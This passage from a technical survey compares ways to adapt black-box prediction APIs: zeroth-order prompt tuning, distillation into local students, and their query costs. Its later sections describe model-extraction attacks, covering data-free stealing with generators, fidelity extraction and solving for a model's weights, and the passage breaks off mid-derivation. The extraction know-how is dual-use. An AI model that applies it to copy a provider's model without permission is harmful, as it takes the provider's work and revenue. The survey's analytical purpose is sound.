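BlackVIP estimates the gradient $\hat g$ with SPSA, at two queries per picture and step, and adds momentum to smooth out the noise:

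$$m_{i+1} = \beta m_i - a_i\,\hat g(\phi_i + \beta m_i), \qquad \phi_{i+1} = \phi_i + m_{i+1}$$

Here $a_i$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the share of the previous movement that carries over. The method measures the gradient at the point where momentum alone would take it, so it can correct a bad movement before completing it.

Across 14 image datasets, with CLIP as the API model, BlackVIP raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 64.0% and improved on unadapted CLIP on 13. BAR averaged 61.4% and improved on six. Training a frame with exact gradients gave an average of 71.1%. On EuroSAT, BAR was more accurate than BlackVIP (77.2% against 73.1%), even though BlackVIP has fewer parameters.

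The encoder's pretraining seems to matter more than the number of parameters. On EuroSAT, BlackVIP scored 49.5% with a randomly initialised encoder, barely above CLIP's 47.9%. An encoder trained on ImageNet labels gave 65.2%, and one trained without labels gave 73.1%. Removing the momentum correction from the best version lowered the score by less than four points.

Prompts that depend on the picture are also more flexible. Oh and colleagues built a test in which the digit to be recognised is at the edge of the image and a decoy is in the centre. BlackVIP reached 69.1% accuracy and BAR 34.0%, although a trainable frame with exact gradients reached 86.8%.

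### When most slopes are zero

Zeroth-order methods can provably need fewer queries when the gradient is sparse. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 values and only one of them affects the loss. Testing the values in turn could take 1,000 probes, but 11 are enough. The first probe moves every value up, which gives the slope. Across the other ten, each value moves up or down in its own pattern. Ten probes allow 1,024 patterns, so every value can have a different one, and the signs of the ten changes in loss identify the value responsible.

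With $s$ non-zero slopes, the same approach needs a number of probes proportional to $s\log d$. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, move the values up or down at random and record each change in the loss, divided by the probe size, as $y_i$. They then look for a gradient $v$ that explains the changes with at most $s$ non-zero entries:

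$$\hat g = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert Zv - y\rVert \quad\text{with at most } s \text{ non-zero entries in } v$$

Each row of $Z$ holds one pattern of ups and downs. Both sides also have a scaling factor that doesn't affect the solution. If 100 of the EuroSAT border's 37,000 slopes were non-zero, the range of constants they used would give about 1,050 to 4,200 probes per gradient. For convex losses, the total number of queries grows with $s/\varepsilon$ instead of $d/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

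The proof requires that at most $s$ slopes are non-zero at every point the search might visit, and that the sum of all the curvature entries is bounded. Cai and colleagues tested the method on attacks that fool classifiers, where earlier work had found gradients to be roughly sparse. A border that has to improve the answers for every photograph may well need small contributions from thousands of pixels, in which case most of the saving in queries would disappear.

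### Choosing words instead of numbers

Since commercial text APIs accept only words, Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, searched over words directly. Their method, BDPL, gives each of 50 positions in the prompt its own probability distribution over about 100 candidate words and phrases from the training texts. The customer tunes these 5,000 or so probabilities. If $P(T)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $T$ and $\mathcal{L}(T)$ is its loss, then

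$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(T)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(T)\,\nabla \ln P(T)\big]$$

This identity, the policy gradient, turns a slope into an average that the customer can estimate by sampling. BDPL draws $I$ prompts and computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(\mathcal{L}(T^{(k)}) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}\big)\,\nabla \ln P(t_i^{(k)})$$

for position $i$, where $t_i^{(k)}$ is the word there in prompt $k$ and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss. Words from prompts that did better than average become more likely. Subtracting the average reduces the variance, much as subtracting $f(w)$ does in a finite difference. The formula has no probe size, so the conflict between small probes and coarse outputs doesn't arise. Replacing whole words should also change the output by more than a tiny shift in pixels does.

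With RoBERTa as the API model and a limit of 8,000 calls, BDPL averaged 45.8 over 11 tasks. Black-Box Tuning averaged 43.1, a hand-written prompt 36.4 and full fine-tuning 51.5. Training used batches of 16 texts, so if each call carried a full batch, the limit allowed 128,000 queries.

Diao and colleagues also ran BDPL on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, where the search converged within 12,000 calls in the cases they examined. On Davinci, the largest model, BDPL averaged 55.0 and cost about $162. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trained the weights on the customer's data, scored 57.2 for $423, and a hand-written prompt scored 44.0 for $25. On the smaller Babbage, BDPL scored 43.0 and the fine-tuning service 40.7, and BDPL cost half as much. These are 2022 prices. BDPL also needs probabilities to compute its loss, and OpenAI's most capable models no longer return them.

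The best-performing prompts were strings of unrelated common words, such as "time game second family". Prompts learned on one set of reviews also helped on two other sets, so customers with similar tasks could share the cost of a search.

### Steering the API model with a local one

A student trained by distillation has gradients that the customer can compute, and these can guide the search on the API model. Han, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *When Gradient Descent Meets Derivative-Free Optimization*, combine the two routes in a method called GDFO. They first distil RoBERTa, again standing in for the API model, into BERT, another openly available language model. They then freeze the student and use its gradients to train a small generator that writes a prompt $p_{GD}$ for each text. Meanwhile CMA-ES searches for $z$ using the API model's own loss, as in Black-Box Tuning. The final prompt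 is a weighted average:

$$p = \alpha\, p_{GD} + (1-\alpha)(p_0 + Az), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

GDFO averaged 81.9 on the seven tasks that Sun and colleagues used, compared with 79.0 for BBTv2, a successor to Black-Box Tuning that inserts prompts at every layer of the model. Removing GDFO's evolutionary search lowered its scores by an average of 6.5%, and removing the distillation lowered accuracy on SNLI from 62.5% to 58.5%. It is a little surprising that gradients from a BERT student help to tune RoBERTa, because the two models learned their numerical representations of words separately. Using a copy of RoBERTa as the student raised accuracy on SST-2 slightly, from 92.4% to 93.2%.

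Han and colleagues report 8,000 API calls, but their pseudocode also queries the API model throughout distillation. Each of the 2,000 distillation passes puts a new random prompt in front of every training text, so the customer can't reuse stored answers. With 32 training texts, this adds 64,000 queries to the 256,000 in the main search.

### BETA: one query per image

BETA gets the gradient for its 39,936-value border entirely from a local model. Zhang, Niu and colleagues designed it for test-time adaptation (*Adapting in the Dark*, 2026), where the customer has no labels, only a stream of pictures that differ from the API model's training data, for example because they are blurred. BETA adjusts the border as the pictures arrive. The team includes everyone who wrote *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*.

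Each picture with its border goes once to the API and once to a small local steering model. BETA mixes the two answers, $p_B$ from the API and $p_S$ from the steering model:

$$p_H = \alpha\,p_S + (1-\alpha)\,p_B, \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

It then changes the border to lower the entropy of $p_H$, which makes the mixture more confident. The gradient flows only through the steering model, and the API's answer counts as a constant. The entropy splits into three parts:

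$$\mathrm{Ent}(p_H) = J + 0.4\,\mathrm{Ent}(p_S) + 0.6\,\mathrm{Ent}(p_B)$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}$ is entropy and $J$ is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as their predictions diverge. Suppose the steering model gives a photograph 0.5 for forest, 0.4 for pasture and 0.1 for river, while the API gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Lowering the steering model's own entropy would push that model towards forest. The mixture is (0.32, 0.58, 0.10), in which pasture has the highest probability, so BETA pushes the steering model towards pasture instead.

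Maximising confidence is risky, because a border can do it perfectly by making every picture look like the same class. BETA therefore ignores pictures on which the steering model's entropy is above 90% of the maximum. It also penalises borders that move the steering model's answer far from its answer to the plain picture, a penalty that needs no further API queries. It gradually adapts the steering model's normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network.

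The main test used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage. A classifier with 87 million weights simulated the API model, and the steering model had 22 million.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering model alone, unadapted | 39.5% |
| Student distilled from the API model during the test | 50.3% |
| API model alone | 55.5% |
| Best zeroth-order method, 16 queries per picture | 56.0% |
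| Adapted steering model averaged with the API model | 57.1% |
| BETA without the filter and the penalty | 51.6% |
| BETA | 62.6% |

The zeroth-order methods also minimised entropy, but without BETA's safeguards, and the accuracy of one of them on low-contrast pictures fell from 32.6% to 4.1%. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about zeroth-order optimisation with labels. Two methods with full access to the API model's weights did better than BETA, at 63.6% and 65.8%.

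It is less clear why BETA works. Zhang, Niu and colleagues temporarily opened up the API models to compare the gradient of each model's entropy with the steering model's. The cosine between them was about 0.0006, while a random direction in 39,936 dimensions typically gives 0.005, so the steering model's gradient was no better a guide to the API model's than chance. They argue that BETA succeeds because its gradient agrees with the full gradient of the mixture's entropy. But BETA's gradient is one of the full gradient's two parts, so some agreement is inevitable, and that agreement doesn't show that the API model's own answers improve.

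The pseudocode returns the top class from either the API model or the mixture, and it is unclear which of the two the accuracy figures describe. If they describe the mixture, part of the gain may come from the steering model's improved answers. However, the simple average in the table reached only 57.1%, which suggests that those answers don't explain the whole gain.

BETA reportedly costs 250 times less than zeroth-order optimisation on Clarifai's commercial API, which charges $0.0032 a query. It gained 5.2 points of accuracy on low-contrast pictures for $0.40, while a zeroth-order method needed over $100 for a comparable gain. This comparison covers one kind of image damage on one API, and $0.40 buys only about 125 queries. Accuracy measured on so few pictures has a standard error of about 4 points. In a larger test covering all 15 kinds of damage at $5 each, BETA raised average accuracy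 from 44.3% to 54.7%. This is much better evidence that BETA works on a real service, but it doesn't support the factor of 250 because the test left out zeroth-order methods as infeasible at that budget.

A weak steering model limits the gain, which fell from 7.1 points to 2.7 when the steering model had 6 million weights instead of 22 million. For specialised tasks, the customer can build a steering model from a small public CLIP model and the class names, but this fails if CLIP can't match the names to images. If the API model gives a wrong class high probability, BETA pulls the decision boundary towards that class. BETA also needs the API to return the probability of every class.

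On EuroSAT, BETA raised CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% to 53.3% without any labels. The 42.0% is lower than the 47.9% in the running example, perhaps because the researchers worded the class names differently. In the ledger, BETA has $Q_{\text{train}} = 0$ and $c = 1$, the same as using the API model unadapted. A customer with 160 labelled photographs would still do better to use them, since BlackVIP reached 73.1% and BAR 77.2% with that many.

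## The query costs of the two routes compared

Distillation takes 160 queries on the EuroSAT task, while zeroth-order methods have taken millions. The argument for distillation has four premises: the API's answers stay valid while the student learns, the student has exact gradients, its network can pick out the features that matter for the task, and the customer wants accurate answers and doesn't mind which model gives them. The first two premises hold because stored answers don't expire and any student on the customer's own machine has exact gradients. The third is less certain, and a student without good features can do worse than the unadapted API.

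### Why stored answers can be reused

Write $\theta$ for the student's weights, $q_\theta(x)$ for its output on a photograph $x$, and $p(x)$ for the API's answer. The slope of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\ell\big(p(x), q_\theta(x)\big) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial q_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

The API's answer appears here only as a constant. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) also note in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that the API model's predictions don't depend on the student's weights, so the student's gradient needs no gradient from the API model. The target $p(x)$ remains correct for $x$ no matter how often the student changes.

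In reprogramming, the adjustable numbers $w$ change what the API model receives. A difference such as $f(w+hu) - f(w)$ measures the slope only at the current prompt. After the prompt moves a distance $\delta$, that slope may have changed by up to $L\delta$, where $L$ is the largest curvature. Old measurements remain somewhat useful for a while, which is why BlackVIP can use momentum, but the customer must keep buying new ones while the prompt is moving.

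A customer who picks a bad step size for the student can start again with the same 160 answers, but a failed zeroth-order run uses up its queries. Published totals may not include these queries. Truong and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their budgets leave out the queries used to tune the settings.

### The formulas

Let $n$ be the number of training photographs, $E$ the number of passes over them, $q$ the number of random directions per step, and $N$ the number of photographs the customer classifies later. The two totals are

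$$Q_{\text{distillation}} = n, \qquad Q_{\text{zeroth-order}} = E\,n\,(q+1) + N$$

With 160 training photographs, 100 passes and 10 directions, the second formula gives the 176,000 training queries of the earlier example. Classifying the 8,100 test images brings the total to 184,100. Distillation uses 160 queries for training and testing combined.

Even if zeroth-order training were free, the student would be cheaper once 160 photographs had been processed after training. In a busy application, this later use may account for most of the cost. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, a million photographs would cost about $1,800, regardless of the prompt's quality. The student needs some local hardware, but it needn't be slow. On one gaming card, Zhang and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds per image for their student, 120 for unadapted CLIP and 170 for BlackVIP.

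### AReS

Zhang and colleagues' method, AReS, combines distillation with local reprogramming. It adds one trainable layer on top of a frozen, pretrained image network. It sends each training photograph to the API once, stores the returned probabilities, and trains the new layer for 100 passes to match them. The researchers call this stage priming rather than distillation because they don't expect the primed model to solve the task yet, but it uses the ordinary distillation loss. AReS then freezes the layer and tunes a border around the photographs for 200 passes, using the true labels and exact gradients through the local network. All later photographs go to the local network instead of the API.

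Priming also works when the API's classes differ from the customer's. If the API names everyday objects, for example, the new layer learns to predict those names for the customer's photographs. A table of probabilities, estimated from the labelled photographs, then maps the names to the customer's classes.

The main comparison used CLIP as the API model, 16 labelled images per class and ten tasks. The last column gives the result of tuning a border with exact gradients through CLIP, which an API customer can't do.

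| Task | CLIP unadapted | BAR | BlackVIP | AReS | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Textures | 43.9% | 46.8% | 45.3% | 48.2% | 62.0% |
| Human actions | 66.9% | 64.2% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 74.0% |
| Food101 | 85.9% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Traffic signs | 21.0% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| EuroSAT | 47.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
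| Pets | 89.1% | 88.4% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Cars | 65.2% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 43.2% | 66.2% |
| Scenes | 62.6% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 17.9% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Average | 57.2% | 61.4% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 74.4% |
| Queries, in millions | 0.12 | 613 | 754 | 0.02 | 16.8 |

The query totals cover training and testing on all ten tasks. AReS sent each of the 16,704 training images once, while BAR used an average of about 37,000 queries per training image and BlackVIP about 45,000. The total for exact gradients works out at 1,000 passes over the training images. BAR used 36 times as many queries as exact gradients and still averaged 13 points less. Training took 3.7 hours for AReS, 186 for BAR and 198 for BlackVIP.

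The difference in queries is clear and very large, but the difference in accuracy is much less certain, since AReS beat BlackVIP on five tasks and lost on the other five. AReS's average accuracy is 2.5 points higher because its large gains on flowers, traffic signs, satellite images and house numbers outweigh its large losses on food and cars.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that uses GPT-4 to help search for better text prompts. It averaged 54.5%, worse than unadapted CLIP, and used five billion calls.

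### How much comes from the API

A customer with labels can also train a local network without using the API. On EuroSAT, tuning a border around the images for the local network gave 70.6% accuracy, training a new output layer gave 73.8%, and doing both gave 80.1%. AReS reached 85.7%, so the API's predictions added 5.6 points. An output layer trained only on the API's predictions, with no border, scored 45.6%, slightly below CLIP itself.

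The same comparison with different numbers of labelled images gives:

| Images per class | BlackVIP | Local training only | AReS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.3% | 59.7% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 73.3% | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| 32 | 72.9% | 86.5% | 91.6% |

Using the API's answers adds five or six points at every size, which is a good gain for a few hundred queries. BlackVIP hardly improves with more labels. With 16 images per class, it does worse than a single output layer trained locally, which needs no queries.

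With four images per class, BlackVIP scores three points higher than AReS, which has too few examples to train its local parts well. At BlackVIP's average of 45,000 queries per image, reaching that score would take 1.8 million queries. Labelling another 40 photographs and using AReS gives a higher score than BlackVIP reached at any training-set size tested.

The choice of local network affects accuracy more than the choice of API model. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of CLIP as the API model, with unadapted accuracies from 32.6% to 47.9%. With the same local network, AReS scored 81.8%, 81.9%, 82.0% and 85.7%. Three of these are within two points of local training alone. When they replaced the local network with the older ResNet-50, the average fell from 82.9% to 68.1%.

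Poor answers from the API can make a model less accurate than one trained locally without it. On EuroSAT, local training reached 80.1%, while AReS reached 73.1% with LLaVA as the API model and 70.7% when CLIP returned only its top label. AReS matched local training when CLIP also returned that label's score, and reached 85.0% with the top five scores. A customer who gets only labels should therefore consider training without the API. The customer can train both versions from the same stored answers and compare them on held-out photographs without further queries.

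Zhang and colleagues report that AReS beats local reprogramming by 27.2 points across the ten tasks. This gap overstates the API's contribution because the local baseline tunes only a border and keeps the network's original output layer, with its ImageNet classes. On EuroSAT, training a new output layer as well closed most of the gap. They ran that stronger baseline only on EuroSAT, so its average over the ten tasks is unknown.

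A separate experiment used ordinary ImageNet classifiers as the API model and the full training sets, which total 216,359 images. With the best API model and local network, BlackVIP averaged 34.8% accuracy after 2.6 billion queries. Tuning a border for the local network gave 45.3% without any API queries. AReS raised this to 50.4% with one query per image, and exact gradients through the API model gave 56.8%.

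On the flower task in this experiment, the API model was right and the local network wrong on 34.6% of the test images. AReS learned to classify just over half of these correctly, which gives an idea of how much knowledge passes to the student.

### When the student isn't good enough

On food and cars, AReS fell 17 and 22 points below unadapted CLIP. The local network seems to lack the features that distinguish similar dishes or car models, and a border and one new layer can't supply them. Local reprogramming without the API reached only 18.0% on food and 5.7% on cars, so priming helped a great deal, but from a very low baseline. Reprogramming also works poorly on food in general, since it lowered accuracy even with exact gradients through CLIP.

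To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues fall back on the unadapted API when the primed student looks too weak. This raised the average accuracy over the ten tasks to 69.3% and the total number of queries to a still tiny 0.06 million. The customer can estimate the API's accuracy by comparing the stored answers with the true labels. With 160 photographs, the estimate has a standard error of about four points, which is small enough to detect a failure as large as the one on food. A customer who falls back on the API has to pay for every later photograph.

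A specialist API can also be hard to learn from. In a test on skin lesions, the API model had been trained on dermatology images and the local network on everyday photographs. The unadapted API model scored 62.5%, BlackVIP 63.2% and AReS 63.6%, so neither method gained enough to matter.

The opposite can happen when the local network can already do the task. On ImageNet, AReS scored 80.1%, while CLIP scored 66.7% unadapted and 67.4% when adapted with exact gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a synergy between the two models. A simpler explanation is that their local networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they could probably recognise these classes before being trained on CLIP's outputs.

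### Whether the zeroth-order methods had enough queries

The most striking results for AReS come from paid services. For LLaVA, whose weights are public, the table gives the number of training queries instead of a dollar cost. All accuracies are for EuroSAT with 160 labelled images, and the dollar costs include the cost of classifying the test set.

| API model | Unadapted | BAR | BlackVIP | AReS |
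|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 34.1%, about $10^6$ queries | 39.4%, about $10^7$ queries | 73.1%, 160 queries |
| GPT-4o | 59.4%, $14.60 | 59.1%, $72.20 | 60.1%, $101.00 | 87.2%, $0.30 |
| Clarifai | – | 68.1%, $48.10 | 72.1%, $67.30 | 83.2%, $0.20 |

The dollar figures suggest that BAR and BlackVIP had far smaller query budgets on the paid services than on CLIP. At 0.18 cents per image for GPT-4o, the $57.60 spent on training BAR buys about 32,000 queries, and the $86.40 spent on BlackVIP buys about 48,000. Clarifai's prices give the same counts. These work out to 200 and 300 queries per training image, compared with averages of 37,000 and 45,000 on CLIP. The paper's appendix on these services doesn't state a training budget or mention the difference.

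Other results suggest that small query budgets do limit these methods. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave several methods 5,000 queries each on 13 image tasks, again with CLIP. BAR averaged 55.7% and BlackVIP 56.6%, both below the 57.3% for a hand-written text prompt. On EuroSAT, BlackVIP scored 44.4%, compared with 73.3% when it had millions of queries. Park and colleagues count each evaluation of the loss on a batch of images as one query, so the 5,000 queries involved many more than 5,000 images.

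Park and colleagues' own method, ZIP, did much better with the same budget, at 63.4% on average and 64.6% on EuroSAT. It tunes eight artificial words in CLIP's text input but describes them with only 417 numbers, and it shortens any gradient estimate longer than $\sqrt{417}$, or about 20. Keeping the count of tuned numbers small matters because, when Park and colleagues used a plain zeroth-order method and increased the number of artificial words from 1 to 64, training became slower and less accurate, while training with exact gradients benefited from a moderate increase. Most API customers can't use ZIP, because it requires an API that accepts artificial words. ZIP also starts from prompts learned on other tasks.

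However, a lack of queries can't fully explain the failures. On LLaVA, BAR and BlackVIP had millions of queries and still did worse than the unadapted model. Good borders exist for LLaVA, since a border trained with exact gradients reached 91.3%, but the zeroth-order methods didn't find them. On Clarifai, BlackVIP reached 72.1% with 48,000 queries, close to its score on CLIP with millions of queries.

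Tsai and colleagues also had some success with very few queries when they reprogrammed commercial services to detect autism. On Microsoft's service they used 1,860, 5,580 and 10,230 queries, with 1, 5 and 10 random directions per step. There were 930 training images, so each run was a single pass through them. Accuracy was 48.2%, 62.3% and 67.8%, against about 50% for guessing. The test set had only 104 images, so each figure has a standard error of nearly five points, but the improvement from the first run to the last is too large to be luck. Two-class tasks may need less from the prompt than ten-class ones.

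Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o is hard to adapt this way because it ignores small changes to its input. In their example, GPT-4o described the pattern added to a picture of a flower but still named the flower correctly. This single example doesn't rule out that a better pattern would help. The outputs are another likely cause, because LLaVA and GPT-4o wrote their confidence scores as text, and such scores can be too coarse or too variable to reflect small changes. Clarifai, the paid service on which the zeroth-order methods worked, returned real probabilities.

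So the GPT-4o experiment does not show whether BAR or BlackVIP could improve that model with enough queries. The answer would make little difference to a customer's decision, because of the price. At the average rates on CLIP, a full run on 160 images would take 5.9 million queries with BAR (roughly $10,600 at GPT-4o's price) and 7.2 million with BlackVIP (roughly $13,000). AReS cost 30 cents. Local training would need no queries and, if it again reached 80.1%, would beat GPT-4o's unadapted accuracy by 20 points.

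### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why a student can do nearly as well as the API model. Let $R_S$ be the API model's expected cross-entropy on the task with its best possible border, and $R_L$ the student's with its own best border. Write $z_S$ and $z_L$ for the two models' logits in that situation. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p - y$, which is never outside the range from −1 to 1. Changing the logits by a total of $\epsilon$ therefore changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, and

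$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j |z_{S,j} - z_{L,j}| \le \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_L \le R_S + \epsilon$$

The proof is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption on the left, that the two models give similar logits after each has received its own border. Priming makes their logits similar on plain photographs, without borders. The second stage then tunes the student's border on the true labels, and nothing in that stage keeps the student's outputs close to those of a reprogrammed API model.

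The bound is also loose unless the match is very close. With ten classes, an average mismatch of 0.1 per logit gives $\epsilon = 1$. Increasing the loss by 1 corresponds to dividing the correct class's probability by about 2.7.

Zhang and colleagues bound the student's loss from below by assuming that the API model is at least as good as the student both before and after reprogramming, so that $R_S \le R_L$. Several of their results seem to conflict with this assumption. AReS beat exact-gradient reprogramming of the API model by 3 points on house numbers and by nearly 13 on ImageNet. On flowers, with ResNet-101 as the API model, it scored 51.3% and exact gradients 42.3%. These results don't strictly refute the assumption, because they are accuracies rather than losses and exact gradients may not find the best border. A customer needs only the theorem's upper bound, $R_L \le R_S + \epsilon$,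 which holds whichever model is better.

### Distillation without any pictures

Distillation loses its low query count when the user has no suitable inputs. The user can then train an image generator to produce useful queries, but this requires gradients through the API model, which have to be estimated from its outputs by zeroth-order methods.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, set up a contest between two networks. The student learns to match the API's answers on generated pictures, and the generator learns to make pictures on which the student and the API model disagree. For a generated picture $x$, the generator's loss is

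$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q_\theta(x)\big)$$

so lowering it increases the disagreement. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the generator's weights has two factors: how the loss changes with the picture, and how the picture changes with the weights. The second factor is exact, because the generator runs locally. Only the first needs the API. A generator has millions of weights, but a small colour picture has just 3,072 values, so estimating the gradient with respect to the picture is far cheaper than estimating it with respect to the weights.

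Each round trains the generator $n_G$ times and the student $n_S$ times on batches of $B$ pictures. With $m$ random directions per gradient estimate, a round takes

$$B\,\big(n_G(m+1) + n_S\big)$$

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used $B = 128$, $n_G = 1$, $n_S = 5$ and $m = 10$, which gives 2,048 queries per round, 11 of every 16 for the generator. Their default budget was 30 million queries. The student also trained ten times per round on stored answers from earlier rounds, which needed no queries and raised its accuracy by an average of 7.3%.

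Truong and colleagues used a similar design with a single direction per estimate. They replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the total absolute difference between logits, because the gradients of the divergence shrink as the student gets closer to the API model. They took the logarithm of each probability and subtracted the average of the logarithms to recover the logits. They used 2 million queries for SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10.

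| Source of the CIFAR-10 results | Pictures sent | Queries | API model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | CIFAR-100 photographs | 50,000 | 92.3% | 82.6% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Generated | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-100 photographs | Not reported | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Truong and colleagues | Generated | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
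| Truong and colleagues | Generated | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| Truong and colleagues, repeating MAZE | Generated | 20 million | 95.5% | 45.6% |

Truong and colleagues failed to reproduce MAZE's results, working from the paper's description because the MAZE team declined to share its code. This failure is a reason for caution about those results. Later work has kept to query budgets of the same size. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) describes 20 million queries as a common setting for CIFAR-10 and finds only a small gain above 10 million. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) sets a limit of 8 million for an API that returns only labels. Twenty million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000 at the $1 to $2 per thousand that image services charged when Orekondy and colleagues tested them.

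The zeroth-order step accounts for only part of these totals. If gradients through the API model needed no extra queries, a round of MAZE would take 768 queries instead of 2,048, or 2.7 times fewer. With one direction per estimate, as in the experiments of Truong and colleagues, the total would fall by only a seventh. Training the student takes over 14 million of their 20 million queries, at one query per generated picture.

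Better gradients wouldn't help much either. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their generator exact gradients through the API model, the student's accuracy rose by an average of 3.8% at budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and the difference was negligible at 30 million. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries when they estimated each gradient from one direction, and after 20 million when they used ten. The estimates do need to point the right way on average. When Truong and colleagues reversed the sign of half of them at random, the student's accuracy never rose above 20%.

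The lack of real photographs therefore accounts for most of the queries, since a student needs millions of generated images to learn what it could learn from tens of thousands of photographs. Suitable photographs aren't always available, and unrelated images work less well. When Truong and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 model using pictures of house numbers, the student reached at most 66.6% accuracy, and with handwritten digits it reached at most 37.2%. The choice of images matters less for easy tasks, and a student trained on the API's answers to pure noise reached 84% on SVHN.

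Even a few real images can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Kariyappa and colleagues tested a version of MAZE that starts with about 100 of the API model's training images and teaches the generator to imitate them. It needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries than the version without data, and its students reached 97% to 100% of the API model's accuracy.

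## What a prediction API gives away

The answers used to train a EuroSAT student also contain information about the API model. A few dozen precise answers can be enough to recover every weight of a very simple model. Researchers have recovered the last layer of commercial language models, but little else.

### Three kinds of extraction

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, classify model extraction by what the copy must match. Here $F(x)$ is the API model's answer to an input $x$, $S(x)$ is the copy's answer, and $y$ is the true class.

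- Task-accuracy extraction maximises the probability that $S(x) = y$ on inputs from the task.
- Fidelity extraction maximises the probability that $S(x) = F(x)$ on some chosen range of inputs.
- Functionally equivalent extraction requires the same output for every possible input.

An invented example shows the difference:

| Input | True class | API model | Accurate copy | Faithful copy | Equivalent copy |
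|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland | Forest | Forest | Forest | Forest | Forest |
| Shaded meadow | Pasture | Forest | Pasture | Forest | Forest |
| Random noise | None | River | Pasture | Pasture | River |

The accurate copy corrects the API model's mistake on the meadow, which lowers its fidelity. The faithful copy repeats the mistake, but it matches the API model only on photographs. The equivalent copy also matches the API model on noise, and would return the same probabilities.

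A copy that always gives the same outputs as the original can still have different weights. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the network's outputs, so no number of queries can reveal which version the API uses.

Of the three, accuracy takes the fewest queries to extract. Jagielski and colleagues used an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures as their API model and sent it about 130,000 ImageNet photographs. A student trained on its answers had the right class among its top five predictions 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels. When the API returned only its five highest scores, the student did just as well, at 85.0%.

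Unlabelled images can reduce the number of queries further. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues queried the API on 250 training images and used the rest without labels, with the student predicting their classes during training. The student reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training on 4,000 queried images. With 4,000 queried images and the unlabelled ones, it reached 93.3%, against the API model's 95.8%. An honest customer with a large archive of satellite photographs could use the same technique.

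Fidelity is harder to get by training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, students reached 93.4% fidelity. Giving a student the same random starting weights and the same order of training examples as the API model raised this only to 93.7%, because calculations on a graphics card vary slightly between runs. On random inputs, fidelity was 60% to 66%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum that a copy reached even with full access to the training data. But Jagielski and colleagues' own students reached 97.6% on SVHN, a set of house-number images, so 93.4% is not a general ceiling.

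### Adaptation or theft

An ordinary user who distils an API model is doing task-accuracy extraction. The EuroSAT customer wants correct labels and is glad if the student avoids the API model's mistakes. The thief described by Jagielski and colleagues has the same goal. This thief has unlabelled data and wants a local model to label it without further queries, which is also true of a customer using AReS.

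Saving money can be a motive for both distillation and extraction, so it doesn't distinguish them. A student model needs no API queries after training, which is one of distillation's main attractions for a customer. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) list avoiding query charges among the motives for extraction in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. In either case, the provider loses charges it may rely on to recover the cost of training.

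Apart from permission, the customer's copying differs from a competitor's mostly in degree. The customer's student covers ten kinds of land use, while a competitor would want everything the product can do. The customer also contributes labels and a pretrained network. On EuroSAT, local training supplied most of the student's accuracy, so it would be odd to call that student a stolen CLIP. It also matters whether the student stays in the customer's office or is sold in competition with the original. The provider can see none of this in a single query, and a customer with a broad enough task may end up with much the same model as a competitor, so the distinction has to rest mainly on permission.

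### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple model that a user can copy without any training. It multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + \beta)}}$$

Rearranging gives the logarithm of the odds:

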